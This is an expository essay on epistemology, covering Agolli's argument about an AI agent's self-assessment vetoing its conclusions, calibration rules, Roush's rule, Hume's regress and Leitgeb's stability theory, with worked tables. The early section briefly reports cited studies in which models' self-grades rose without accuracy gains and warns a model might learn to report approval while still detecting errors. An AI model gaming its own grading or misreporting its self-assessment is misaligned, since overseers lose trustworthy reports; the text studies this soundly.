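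He acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system fits this description. The experiments mostly test whether answers are correct, but his argument is about whether the reasoning was sound, and bad reasoning can lead to a true answer. The experiments also do not show that a useful signal remains hidden from self-assessment after a credible warning. Newer models may report their internal states better than the ones Lindsey tested.

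### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli uses an example to show what would follow if such an agent existed. The agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and an evaluator has warned it about every one. The warnings are accurate nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions rest on faulty reasoning (ill-founded) and 100 rest on sound reasoning (well-founded). For each conclusion it keeps, the agent gains a point if the conclusion is well-founded and loses a point if it is ill-founded. The signal is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the ill-founded ones.

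| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |

With the signal, the agent can do better than it would by either keeping everything or giving everything up. If it had no signal, giving everything up would be the better of those two options.

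The self-assessment cannot use the signal, but Agolli gives it a separate cue, such as a favourable result from a fallible check of the reasoning. The self-assessment approves a conclusion if the cue makes sound reasoning more likely than not. It therefore approves the 60 conclusions with the cue, 40 of which are well-founded, and rejects the 940 without it, only 60 of which are well-founded.

| Signal | Cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | The agent | Its self-assessment |
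|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto matters only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. These cases are unrepresentative because the signal is present in all of them, so they include 57 of the self-assessment's 80 mistakes. The veto would therefore remove 57 well-founded conclusions along with 44 ill-founded ones, and the score would fall from 50 to 37.

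The rejections are still useful. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, with the same gain or loss of one point for each. It can give up 0.2 points to check a conclusion before reporting it. The check reveals whether the reasoning was sound and prevents the report if it was not.

| Policy | Points for keeping | Points for reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the veto and report without checks | 37 | 37 | 74 |
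| Follow the signal and report without checks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Follow the signal and check everything it keeps | 50 | 67 | 117 |
| Follow the signal and check only what the self-assessment rejects | 50 | 73.8 | 123.8 |

The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions but checks them before reporting them. Amelia could likewise keep her belief about the fuel and radio the readings to someone on the ground before deciding whether to fly on.

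The result depends on how good the signal is. The self-assessment rejects 880 ill-founded cases and 60 well-founded ones, so the agent gains by overriding it only if the signal is more than 880/60, or about 15, times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If the signal instead appeared in 10 per cent of ill-founded cases, independently of the cue, following it would still score better than giving up everything, at 95 − 90 = 5, but the veto would raise the score to 38 − 2 = 36. Agolli's argument therefore requires a very good signal, and an agent cannot safely ignore its self-assessment just because it has some ability to detect its own errors.

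### Why agreement is a poor goal

Instead of a veto, a designer could reward the agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that one cannot tell from a conflict which of them is wrong. He describes an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and the agent correctly judges its conclusion unsupported but keeps it. The conflict looks the same as in the software case, but here the agent should give up its conclusion.

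He makes the point more precisely with two imaginary groups of 1,000 conclusions that the agent has been warned about, 100 of them well-founded in each group. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects all 1,000 conclusions, but the agent keeps 140. The two agents appear in the table as "discerning" and "stubborn". An "echo" is a self-assessment that approves whatever the agent keeps.

| | Discerning agent | Stubborn agent |
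|---|---|---|
| Well-founded conclusions among the 140 | 95 | 45 |
| Score for keeping them | 50 | −50 |
| Score with a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments with an echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto harms the discerning agent and helps the stubborn one, while the echo does the reverse. Both agents have the same number of conflicts, so no rule based only on conflicts could treat both correctly. Training for agreement could produce either a veto or an echo, and designers would see the same improvement in agreement whether the agent had become better or worse.

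No study that Agolli cites trains a model for this kind of agreement, but several show how each side might get worse. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models reviewing their answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. Conflict can also be a sign of progress. If the auditing agent had missed the problem with the identifiers when assessing itself and then learned to spot it, the agent would have more conflicts until it also learned to give up conclusions affected by the problem.

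### Comparative Authority

Agolli instead proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Before designers let the self-assessment force withdrawals, they need evidence that this would help the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The agent must also be able to correct its self-assessment using reliable information from the process that keeps its conclusions, without making the self-assessment merely repeat that process's judgments.

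When an agent's self-assessment conflicts with its reasoning, the agent should check that reasoning with a method that does not just repeat it. Where possible, the self-assessment should use the signal or a record of how well the agent decides what to keep, but it should still include separate checks. It can also count for more in deciding what to do than in deciding what to believe. For example, it may justify delaying an irreversible action even when the agent has good reason to keep its conclusion.

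One could object that this only restates the truism that nobody should blindly obey a fallible checker. Agolli answers that the checker here is the agent's own judgement about what its evidence justifies, which the agent seems to have special reason to obey. His example also shows, as the truism does not, that a checker can be right 92 per cent of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent.

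The principle is less convincing as a default for agents that nobody has tested, because it requires the veto to be justified even though wrongly omitting a veto can lose far more than wrongly applying one. In the worked example, an unnecessary veto lowers the agent's score by 13 points. If the agent had no useful signal and kept every conclusion, it would score −800, whereas with a veto it would keep only the 60 conclusions that its self-assessment approves and score 40 − 20 = 20. Extra checks before reporting or acting would limit the damage, but the veto seems safer until designers have measured the signal.

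### What needs testing

Two of Agolli's premises are empirical. One is that an agent can have an internal signal that still distinguishes good reasoning from bad once a credible warning has arrived, and can use it to decide which conclusions to keep. The other is that the agent's self-assessment can lack access to this signal. He proposes four tests:

1. Measure how much more often a candidate signal appears in sound reasoning than in defective reasoning, among the warned cases that the self-assessment rejects. The cases should include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning, so that researchers can tell a signal of soundness from a signal of correctness. The warnings should vary separately in accuracy, in the record of their source and in how assertive they are.
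2. Strengthen or weaken the signal while holding the warning fixed. If the agent is dissociated, it should change which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. Changing the evaluator's record should have the opposite effect when the signal is strong.
3. Compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that uses the signal but keeps its own checks, on investigations that none of the systems saw in training. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents give up more well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings. He expects the combined system to have fewer conflicts without becoming less accurate in what it keeps.
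4. Check whether training has changed the self-assessment itself or only what the model reports. A model might learn to report approval and still be able to find the error when someone asks in a different way.

The second test would also help show whether the agent is akratic. A language model that gives conflicting answers to two prompts may have neither belief. Agolli would attribute both beliefs to an agent only if it used the conclusion as a premise in further reasoning and action, and if its negative judgement affected how it qualified and checked that conclusion. His argument about design does not depend on whether the agent has these beliefs, since a veto would have the same drawbacks in a system with two conflicting processes and no beliefs.

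## How far an estimate of one's reliability should move a belief

If the sleepless doctor accepts that the nurse's remark should make her less sure of the embolism, she still has to work out how much less. Her record suggests a credence of 0.70. But she could get from her record to a credence in several ways, and some rely much less on the evidence about the patient than others.

### Treating oneself as a thermometer

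Someone who knows that a thermometer is right nine times in ten can give credence 0.9 to what it shows. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether people should treat their own opinions the same way. He discusses a rule for this without quite defending it. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, call the rule guess calibration. Under this rule, a person who concludes that q should have a credence in q equal to the reliability she would have expected of that conclusion beforehand.

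Expected reliability is a weighted average, as it was for Roxanne's fuel gauge. If the doctor thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the nurse is right about her lost sleep, her expected reliability is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.74. Christensen's Independence principle requires her to work this out without relying on the diagnosis itself.

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. For example, suppose 10 in 100 patients with certain symptoms have an embolism, and a doctor correctly judges 80 per cent of patients who have one and 80 per cent of those who don't.

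| | Embolism | No embolism |
|---|---|---|
| She diagnoses an embolism | 8 | 18 |
| She rules one out | 2 | 72 |

She is right about 80 patients in 100, but when she diagnoses an embolism she is right only 8 times in 26, or about 0.31. In general, if her credence in q was p before she judged the case, and she is right with probability r whichever answer is true, her credence after concluding that q should be

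pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

As *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* points out, if r is 0.5 this formula gives back p. A pilot who had credence 0.8 in something before a worthless calculation should return to 0.8, not 0.5. Guess calibration can avoid the fallacy if "reliability" means how often conclusions of this kind are correct. The doctor's 0.70 already measures reliability in this sense, because it is how often her confident diagnoses turned out to be right when she hadn't slept.

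### Anton and Ana

A different objection concerns people who misread their evidence. Anton, an anaesthetist, must choose between two doses, A and B. He correctly concludes from the medical evidence that B is right. The hospital chef then confesses that he put mushrooms that distort reasoning in Anton's breakfast, and tells him that doctors in his condition choose the right dose only 60 per cent of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless. Ana faces the same choice with the same evidence, wrongly concludes that A is right, and hears the same confession.

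Under guess calibration, Anton should have credence 0.6 in B and Ana should have credence 0.6 in A. Both are then fully rational, although only Anton read the evidence correctly. In another case from Sliwa and Horowitz, someone with no reason to doubt herself has evidence that supports q to degree 0.8, but she makes a rare mistake and ends up with credence 0.8 in not-q. Under guess calibration, her credence is rational too.

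In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) argues that the rule makes it too easy to be rational. If a person who follows it is highly confident in her conclusion, she must expect to be highly reliable, and under the rule that expectation makes her confidence rational. So anyone who follows the rule seems to be rational, whatever her evidence. Schoenfield accepts that there are ways to resist this argument, but thinks they leave far too few cases in which a person could follow the rule and still be irrational.

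Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose evidential calibration. When a person's evidence favours q over not-q, her credence in q should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that q. An educated guess is the answer she would give if she had to choose.

| | Anton | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Dose the evidence favours | B | B |
| Dose the doctor chose | B | A |
| Guess calibration | 0.6 in B | 0.6 in A |
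| Evidential calibration | 0.6 in B | 0.6 in B |

This rule distinguishes Anton from Ana, but Ana cannot follow it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she thinks the evidence favours A, and she cannot discover her mistake from the chef's confession. If she tries to obey the rule, she will end up with credence 0.6 in the wrong dose. She might suspect that she chose wrongly, but she has no reason to think this more likely than not.

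Evidential calibration takes account of which answer the evidence favours, but not how strongly. Anton's confidence in B should be 0.6 whether the evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this with the example of mathematics. A proof supports its conclusion as strongly as possible, but evidence of faulty reasoning undermines confidence in that conclusion as easily as in any other.

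The rule also gives Anton a credence that differs from his own estimate of the rational one. He knows that the only rational credence is 0.6 in whichever dose the evidence favours, and he has credence 0.6 that it favours B. So he should think there is a 0.6 probability that the rational credence in B is 0.6 and a 0.4 probability that it is 0.4, for an average of 0.52. His own credence in B is 0.6, which may be too high but cannot be too low. This violates Rational Reflection, but Sliwa and Horowitz think such a mismatch is sometimes rational.

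Schoenfield's oracle is a harder case for evidential calibration. A woman predicts sunshine from weather data. The oracle tells her that the data support rain and that her predictions are nearly always wrong. Signs of rain depress her so much that she invents silly arguments for sunshine, while signs of sunshine make her so afraid of disappointment that she predicts rain. Her expected reliability is therefore close to 0. Evidential calibration assigns that credence to rain, because the data favour rain, even though everything she has learned suggests that it will rain. Guess calibration sensibly assigns it to sunshine, because that is what she predicted.

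### Roush's rule

Roush's rule uses the agent's calibration curve instead of a single figure for reliability. She derives the rule from the Principal Principle, which David Lewis named and which requires people to match their credences to the objective probabilities they know about. Someone who knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads should have credence 0.7 in heads. The derivation has four steps:

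1. Suppose that the agent's credence in q is x, and that the objective probability of q when she has this credence is y.
2. It seems to follow that the objective probability of q is y.
3. By the Principal Principle, her credence in q on the supposition that its objective probability is y should be y.
4. So Cr(q | Cr(q) = x and PR(q | Cr(q) = x) = y) = y, where PR stands for objective probability.

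If she then learns that both suppositions are true and conditionalizes, her new credence in q will be y. For the doctor, the hospital's record can serve as the curve:

| Credence she reaches from the evidence | Corrected credence if rested | Corrected credence if sleepless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Her evidence about the patient still matters, because it determines which row applies. Ana can use the rule too. If her credence in dose A is 0.9, but 60 per cent of the claims she holds with that credence are true, she should lower her credence to 0.6. She can follow this instruction, but she still favours the wrong dose. Roush's rule corrects for how often a person is wrong, but does not settle whether she read her evidence rationally.

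If the doctor is not certain which curve applies tonight, she can average the corrected credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each curve is. If c is her credence that the sleepless curve applies, she should move from 0.90 to 0.70c + 0.90(1 − c). This is an application of Jeffrey conditionalization, a form of conditionalization for evidence that remains uncertain.

| Credence that the sleepless curve applies | Corrected credence in an embolism |
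|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

This explains why a smirking practical joker should hardly affect her opinion when a careful nurse should affect it a lot.

The rule can also raise a credence, although most discussions of self-doubt concern people who are too confident. Suppose another doctor underestimates her reliability. She never has a credence above 0.8 in a diagnosis, but 95 per cent of the diagnoses she gives that credence are correct. When she learns this, she should raise her credence in such a diagnosis to 0.95.

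### Objections to Roush's rule

Because the curve concerns embolisms and not what the evidence supports, Roush avoids a problem that *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* finds in a related approach. Suppose a pilot treats her judgement about what her instruments support as another instrument reading. If she learns that this judgement was no better than chance, she should return to her earlier credence about what the instruments support. She will end up at 0.5 only if she started there. But then the instruments alone did not support either answer, and if she realizes this, she can no longer judge that they did. In Roush's rule, the "reading" is instead the agent's credence in q.

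If the doctor is certain of both her credence and the curve, her conditional credence must be 0.90, for the same reason that she must satisfy Self-Respect. The rule, however, requires 0.70. Roush replies that slight uncertainty is enough to make self-doubt coherent, although someone in that state violates the Principal Principle.

This reply may fail if she doubts herself first and revises later, because she may no longer have the conditional credence the rule requires. Let C be the claim that her credence is 0.90 and that the curve gives 0.70 at that point. Suppose she still has credence 0.90 in an embolism but already has credence 0.50 in C. Even if she were certain of the embolism given that C is false, her credence in it given C would have to be at least 0.80, since 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90. Conditionalizing on C would then leave her at 0.80 or higher, not 0.70. The rule therefore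 works best for an agent that corrects itself as the news arrives.

Some philosophers, including Haim Gaifman, have endorsed versions of Self-Respect that apply whatever else the agent supposes. These versions would keep the doctor's conditional credence at 0.90 even if the doctor supposes that the curve gives 0.70. Roush replies that the betting arguments for ordinary Self-Respect do not extend to this stronger principle, and that its answer is baldly counterintuitive.

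The second step of the derivation also leaves out anything else the doctor knows that distinguishes tonight's diagnosis from the earlier ones. Suppose that of the 40 diagnoses she made without sleep and with credence 0.9, 20 relied on a scan and 18 of these were correct. The other 20 relied on symptoms alone, and 10 were correct. If she has a scan tonight, she should use 18/20, or 0.90, and if she has only symptoms, 10/20, or 0.50. The figure of 0.70 is right only if she has no such information.

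A careless choice of cases can even hide the doctor's overconfidence completely. Levinstein criticizes calibration as a "perniciously global property" in *Accuracy Uncomposed*, where he argues against Richard Pettigrew's way of measuring inaccuracy. Whether one credence is calibrated depends on what else the person believes. If the doctor also gave credence 0.9 to 80 easy claims, such as her patients' names, and all of them were true, then 108 of the 120 claims she gave this credence would be true. She would be right exactly 90 per cent of the time, but her diagnoses would be no better. Roush's curve is specific to the proposition in question, which answers part of this worry. But the doctor has to estimate the curve from other cases, so she still must decide which ones are similar enough.

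### Weighing oneself against someone who disagrees

Now suppose the doctor thinks there is an embolism and a colleague thinks there isn't. Let r be her reliability and s her colleague's. Assume that the two answers were equally likely at the start, that each doctor is equally reliable whichever answer is true, and that their errors are independent. Either she is right and her colleague is wrong, which has probability r(1 − s), or the reverse, which has probability (1 − r)s. The odds that she is right are therefore

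r(1 − s) / ((1 − r)s) = [r/(1 − r)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)].

| Her reliability | Her colleague's | Odds that she is right | Her credence in her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 24.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 249.75 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.80 | No finite value | 1 |

If her reliability is 0.99, disagreement from one colleague makes little difference, but several colleagues can outweigh her. When three independent colleagues with reliability 0.80 all disagree with her, the odds that she is right fall to 99/64. A fourth lowers the odds to 99/256, which puts her credence in her answer at about 0.28. If she takes her own reliability to be 1, no number of fallible colleagues can change her mind, so she is in the same position as an agent that is certain of all its beliefs.

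An agent that is uncertain of its reliability can also learn about it from a disagreement. Suppose the doctor thinks she is equally likely to be rested, with reliability 0.90, or impaired, with reliability 0.60. She would disagree with a colleague of reliability 0.80 in 26 per cent of cases if rested and 44 per cent if impaired. When they disagree, her credence that she is impaired should rise from 0.50 to 0.44/(0.26 + 0.44), or about 0.63. An agent certain that it is perfectly reliable would conclude only that the colleague had made a mistake.

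The odds also depend on whether the doctors' errors are independent. Suppose a doctor's reliability is 0.90 and her colleague's is 0.80. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72 per cent of cases, and the odds that she is right when they disagree are 2.25 to 1. If they tend to err on the same patients, both might be right in 75 per cent of cases. She alone is then right in 15 per cent and her colleague alone in 5 per cent, which raises the odds to 3 to 1.

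When both people are equally reliable, the formula gives even odds. White notes that if I treat us both as thermometers, it seems that I cannot reasonably trust my convictions over yours unless I already had reason to think myself more reliable. Some philosophers defend an "equal weight view" of such disagreements, but *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) argues that several obvious ways to make it precise are untenable. Averaging the two credences, for example, gives the wrong result when people agree. If two independent doctors, each with reliability 0.80, give the same answer, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so credence in their answer should be about 0.94, but averaging would leave it at 0.80.

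### Filtering reports by trust

Belief sets have no numbers to put into this formula, but an agent can still decide which reports to accept. Hunter's *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) adds a step before ordinary AGM revision. For each source, the agent sorts the possible situations into groups, and it trusts the source to identify the right group but not to distinguish situations within it. Hunter later developed this approach with Richard Booth.

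In Hunter's example, a patient believes that she is healthy and that the diamond in her necklace is real. Her doctor tells her that she has a throat infection and, by the way, that the diamond is a fake. She trusts him about infections but not about jewellery, so she revises in two steps:

1. She widens the report from "infected, with a fake diamond" to everything the doctor cannot distinguish from this, which leaves "infected, with a real or fake diamond".
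2. She revises her beliefs by the wider report. If she changes them no more than she has to, she now believes that she is infected and that her diamond is real.

Hunter proves that the agent's beliefs stay the same if it does not trust the source to distinguish anything. If it trusts the source about everything, he proves that the result is ordinary AGM revision. Success therefore holds only for reports the agent fully trusts. To handle conflicts between trusted sources, he replaces the groups with a measure of distance, so that the agent can trust one source more than another and believe the more trusted reports.

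Hunter suggests that observations could enter this system as reports the agent makes to itself "with complete trust". A self-doubting agent could instead limit its trust in itself. For example, the doctor might trust her eyes to tell a visible clot from a clear scan, but not trust her tired reasoning to tell an embolism from other illnesses. If she applied this filter first, she would not accept her diagnosis.

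But the filter works only on new reports, so if she has already accepted the diagnosis when the nurse speaks, distrusting its source does not remove it from her belief set. She would have to contract by the diagnosis, restore whatever she had believed about the embolism before, and then put the diagnosis through the filter as if it were new. This requires her to remember where the belief came from. Roush's rule requires less memory, because the doctor needs only her present credence and its curve, but she has to know her reliability much more precisely.

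### Hume's regress

All these rules depend on an estimate of the agent's reliability, which may itself be wrong. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that this threatens every belief. He observed that even an expert mathematician does not fully trust a new proof until he has rechecked it and his colleagues have approved it. The mathematician should therefore reduce his certainty to allow for mistakes. But his estimate of how often he makes them is also fallible, so he should reduce his confidence again, and so on without end. Hume concluded that if people followed reason alone, they would lose all their original confidence.

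A simple version of the argument multiplies the probabilities. Suppose the doctor's credence in an embolism is 0.90, and she thinks each check on her judgement has a 0.90 chance of being sound. Her credence falls to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 after one check, 0.73 after two, and about 0.005 after fifty.

The product is the probability that her judgement and all the checks are right. It is not her credence in an embolism, because there may be an embolism even if a check is faulty. If we treated it as her credence, the same reasoning would make someone who began with credence 0.90 that there was no embolism almost certain that there was one. If a faulty check would make everything before it worthless and leave her at 0.50, her credence after one check should be 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.86.

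The table shows what happens if she continues. In the last column, each check is ten times less likely to be faulty than the one before, so their chances of being sound are 0.90, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

| Number of checks | Hume's product | Credence with equal doubts | Credence with shrinking doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
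| 10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

A weaker version of Hume's conclusion therefore still holds. If every check raises an equally serious new doubt, and each doubt, if correct, would make her judgement worthless, her confidence falls until she has no opinion. But if the doubts shrink fast enough, she keeps most of her confidence.

Hume also assumed that each new doubt must lower confidence. This is true of a mathematician who begins at credence 1, since any correction can only be downwards, but it need not be true of someone who begins below 1. Ava could reasonably keep her credence about the election while doubting that it was exactly right. Similarly, the doctor can doubt her estimate of her reliability without changing it, as long as she thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high, by the same amount. To change it, she needs a reason to suspect an error in one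 direction, such as a record of overconfidence.

She also should not apply the same correction twice, because the sleepless curve describes the credences she reaches before any correction, and her corrected credences already match her record. The curve lowers her credence from 0.90 to 0.70. If she then looked up 0.70, which is halfway between two entries in the table, she might mistakenly lower it again to 0.55. She would need a separate record of her corrected credences to justify another change.

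These replies assume that she can still reason about her reliability. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* denies that an agent must treat every inference as an instrument reading before relying on it, a requirement that would start its own regress. Hume thought instead that people by nature cannot help forming beliefs and cannot follow such remote doubts for long. This explains why they keep their beliefs, but does not show whether they are entitled to them.

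The hardest case is evidence that someone reasons badly about everything, including her own reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz see no stable answer to what she should believe, and find it plausible that rationality's requirements are undefined for her. The sleepless doctor's case is easier because other people compiled her record, and she only has to read one line of it.

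## Beliefs and methods that are stable by their own lights

When the sleepless doctor lowers her credence from 0.90 to 0.70, she needs a reason to stay at 0.70, or further thought might move her again. Philosophers and logicians have described several ways beliefs can be stable, each of which protects an agent against something different.

| What is stable | What it protects against | What can still upset it |
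|---|---|---|
| A credence or method that rates itself best by its own standard | Changing one's mind without new evidence | New evidence |
| A belief that stays probable given any evidence consistent with it | Losing the belief to unexpected evidence | Evidence that contradicts it, or a finer division of the possibilities |
| A belief set to which introspection adds nothing | Changing one's mind by reflecting on what one believes | New information about the world |

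In each case the agent judges its stability from its own point of view, so a stable belief may still be false.

### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis asked how someone should choose an inductive method, a systematic way of setting credences by the evidence. Anyone would want the most accurate method, but estimating a method's accuracy itself requires a method. Lewis compared this to choosing between consumer magazines that rate each other, where a shopper would need to know which magazine to read before using its ratings to decide.

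Lewis called a method immodest if someone who used it would estimate that it was at least as accurate as any rival. He argued that people should trust only immodest methods. If a person trusts her method, and it implies that a rival is more accurate, she should switch to the rival. She should keep switching until she reaches an immodest method.

Not every immodest method deserves trust. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

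To find out how many methods the requirement excludes, Lewis applied it to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method adds λ imaginary cases to the observed ones, divided equally among the k kinds of case there could be. If s is the number of observed cases and sᵢ the number of kind i, the credence that the next case will be of kind i is

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

A higher λ makes the method more cautious. For example, suppose patients on a new drug either recover or do not, so k is 2.

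| Patients observed so far | Credence that the next will recover, λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 recovered | 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 8 of 10 recovered | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Lewis measured accuracy by the squared errors in each method's estimates, and concluded that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given evidence. But if all the observed cases are of the same kind, that value is 0, so a doctor who had seen one patient recover would have to be certain that the next one would. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to look for a different measure of accuracy.

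His measure covered the estimates each method would make from every sample of a certain size, including samples that the person's evidence already rules out. If the measure covers only the credences each method recommends on her actual evidence, and uses squared errors, every value of λ becomes immodest. The requirement then does not help her choose between them.

### Scoring a credence

The reason lies in how squared errors work. The Brier score penalizes a credence by its squared distance from the truth. If an agent with credence p in a proposition considers adopting credence x instead, it expects a penalty of

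p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

If an agent with credence p in a claim is scored by squared error, its expected penalty for adopting credence x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². This is lowest when x equals p, so the agent always expects its present credence to do best. At credence 0.7, it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Moving to 0.8 would raise the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22, so it has no reason to move without new evidence.

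Scoring rules with this property are called "strictly proper". If the penalty were instead just the distance from the truth, an agent with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it stayed there and only 0.30 if it moved to 1, so it would have a reason to become certain of anything it thought more likely than not. This is a good argument against using plain distance, but it assumes that an agent with a reasonable credence should not expect a different one to score better. Someone who chooses a scoring rule for this reason cannot then treat the immodesty of her credences as independent evidence in their favour.

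Many rival credences also pass the same test. The table gives the penalties that three doctors with different credences in an embolism would expect.

| Doctor's credence | Expected penalty for 0.3 | For 0.7 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Each doctor expects her own credence to do best, although they disagree completely about what to believe. The doctor with credence 0.9 expects a smaller penalty than any of the others expect. But when the sleepless doctor gave this credence to 40 diagnoses, only 28 were correct, so her average penalty was 0.25. A credence of 0.7 in each would have lowered it to 0.21.

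The test does exclude incoherent credences. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.7 that it will not. Her total penalty will be 0.58 whatever the weather, but it would be 0.50 if she had credence 0.5 in each. Bruno de Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. Immodesty is therefore a sign of consistency, but it is not enough to show that a credence is reasonable.

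An agent can also be both immodest in Lewis's sense and modest in Elga's. For example, the viewer of the unmarked clock has credence 2/3 that the hand is at an even number. She expects this credence to score better than any other fixed number, but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that it is the ideal credence.

### Beliefs that survive new evidence

In Hannes Leitgeb's theory, set out in papers including *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), a proposition is stable if its probability stays above one half, or some higher threshold, given any evidence that is consistent with it and has a positive probability. According to Mierzewski's *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), Leitgeb's rule is that an agent should believe the logically strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it.

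Suppose Dr Adams is sure that a patient has exactly one of three illnesses, and gives credence 0.40 to an embolism, 0.35 to pneumonia and 0.25 to lupus. The third column gives the lowest credence that each proposition could have after evidence consistent with it.

| Proposition | Credence now | Lowest credence | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| Not lupus | 0.75 | 0.58 | Yes |
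| Not pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.42 | No |
| Not an embolism | 0.60 | 0.38 | No |

Adams's credence in "not lupus" would be lowest if she learned that there is no embolism, but it would still be 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. She should therefore believe that the patient does not have lupus, and have no opinion on which of the other illnesses he has. If she had believed everything with a credence above one half, she would have ruled out all three illnesses and contradicted herself.

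At this threshold, a proposition is stable if each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false combined. Here 0.40 and 0.35 are both greater than 0.25.

In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, Adams's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, but it would fall to 0.50 if she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The proposition that ticket 1 will lose is therefore not stable, and neither is any other interesting proposition about the lottery. She should believe only that some ticket will win. This avoids the lottery paradox, in which a person believes of every ticket that it will lose and also believes that one will win.

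A serious objection is that the result depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. If Adams distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, and she should believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same problem can arise with her patient if she divides the embolism into one in the left lung and one in the right, with credence 0.20 in each. If she then learned that he had either lupus or an embolism in the left lung, her credence that he did not have lupus would be 0.20/0.45, or 0.44. "Not lupus" is therefore no longer stable, and she should stop believing it, although she has learned nothing about the patient.

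Leitgeb accepts that what a person believes depends on how the possibilities are divided, and he treats that division as part of the context in which the person is thinking. This is plausible for the lottery, where people do seem to change their minds about a ticket once they start comparing it with the others. It is less plausible that thinking about which lung is affected should make a doctor less willing to rule out lupus.

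The rule also has unusual consequences for belief revision. Suppose a test proves that the patient does not have lupus. Adams already believed this, so by Vacuity her beliefs should stay the same. But her credence in an embolism rises from 0.40 to 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. "Embolism" is now stable, and she comes to believe it. She keeps all her old beliefs, but the new one does not follow from them and the test result.

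Mierzewski explains that some departure of this kind from the AGM theory is hard to avoid. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin proved that, under plausible assumptions, no AGM method of revision can track conditionalization. A method tracks conditionalization if an agent ends up with the same beliefs whether it forms beliefs and then revises them, or updates its credences and then forms beliefs. Leitgeb's rule does this by giving up some of the AGM postulates. His later, more permissive theory, the Humean thesis, still requires the agent's beliefs to be jointly stable, but doesn't require them to include everything that follows from the strongest stable proposition.

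The protection covers the agent's beliefs taken together, and a single belief may be less secure. Before the scan, the doctor in the earlier example had credence 0.81 that there was an embolism and that the scan would show it. This is the strongest stable proposition, so she should believe both parts. A clear scan contradicts the second part and lowers her credence in the first from 0.90 to 0.50, which is too low for her to keep believing it.

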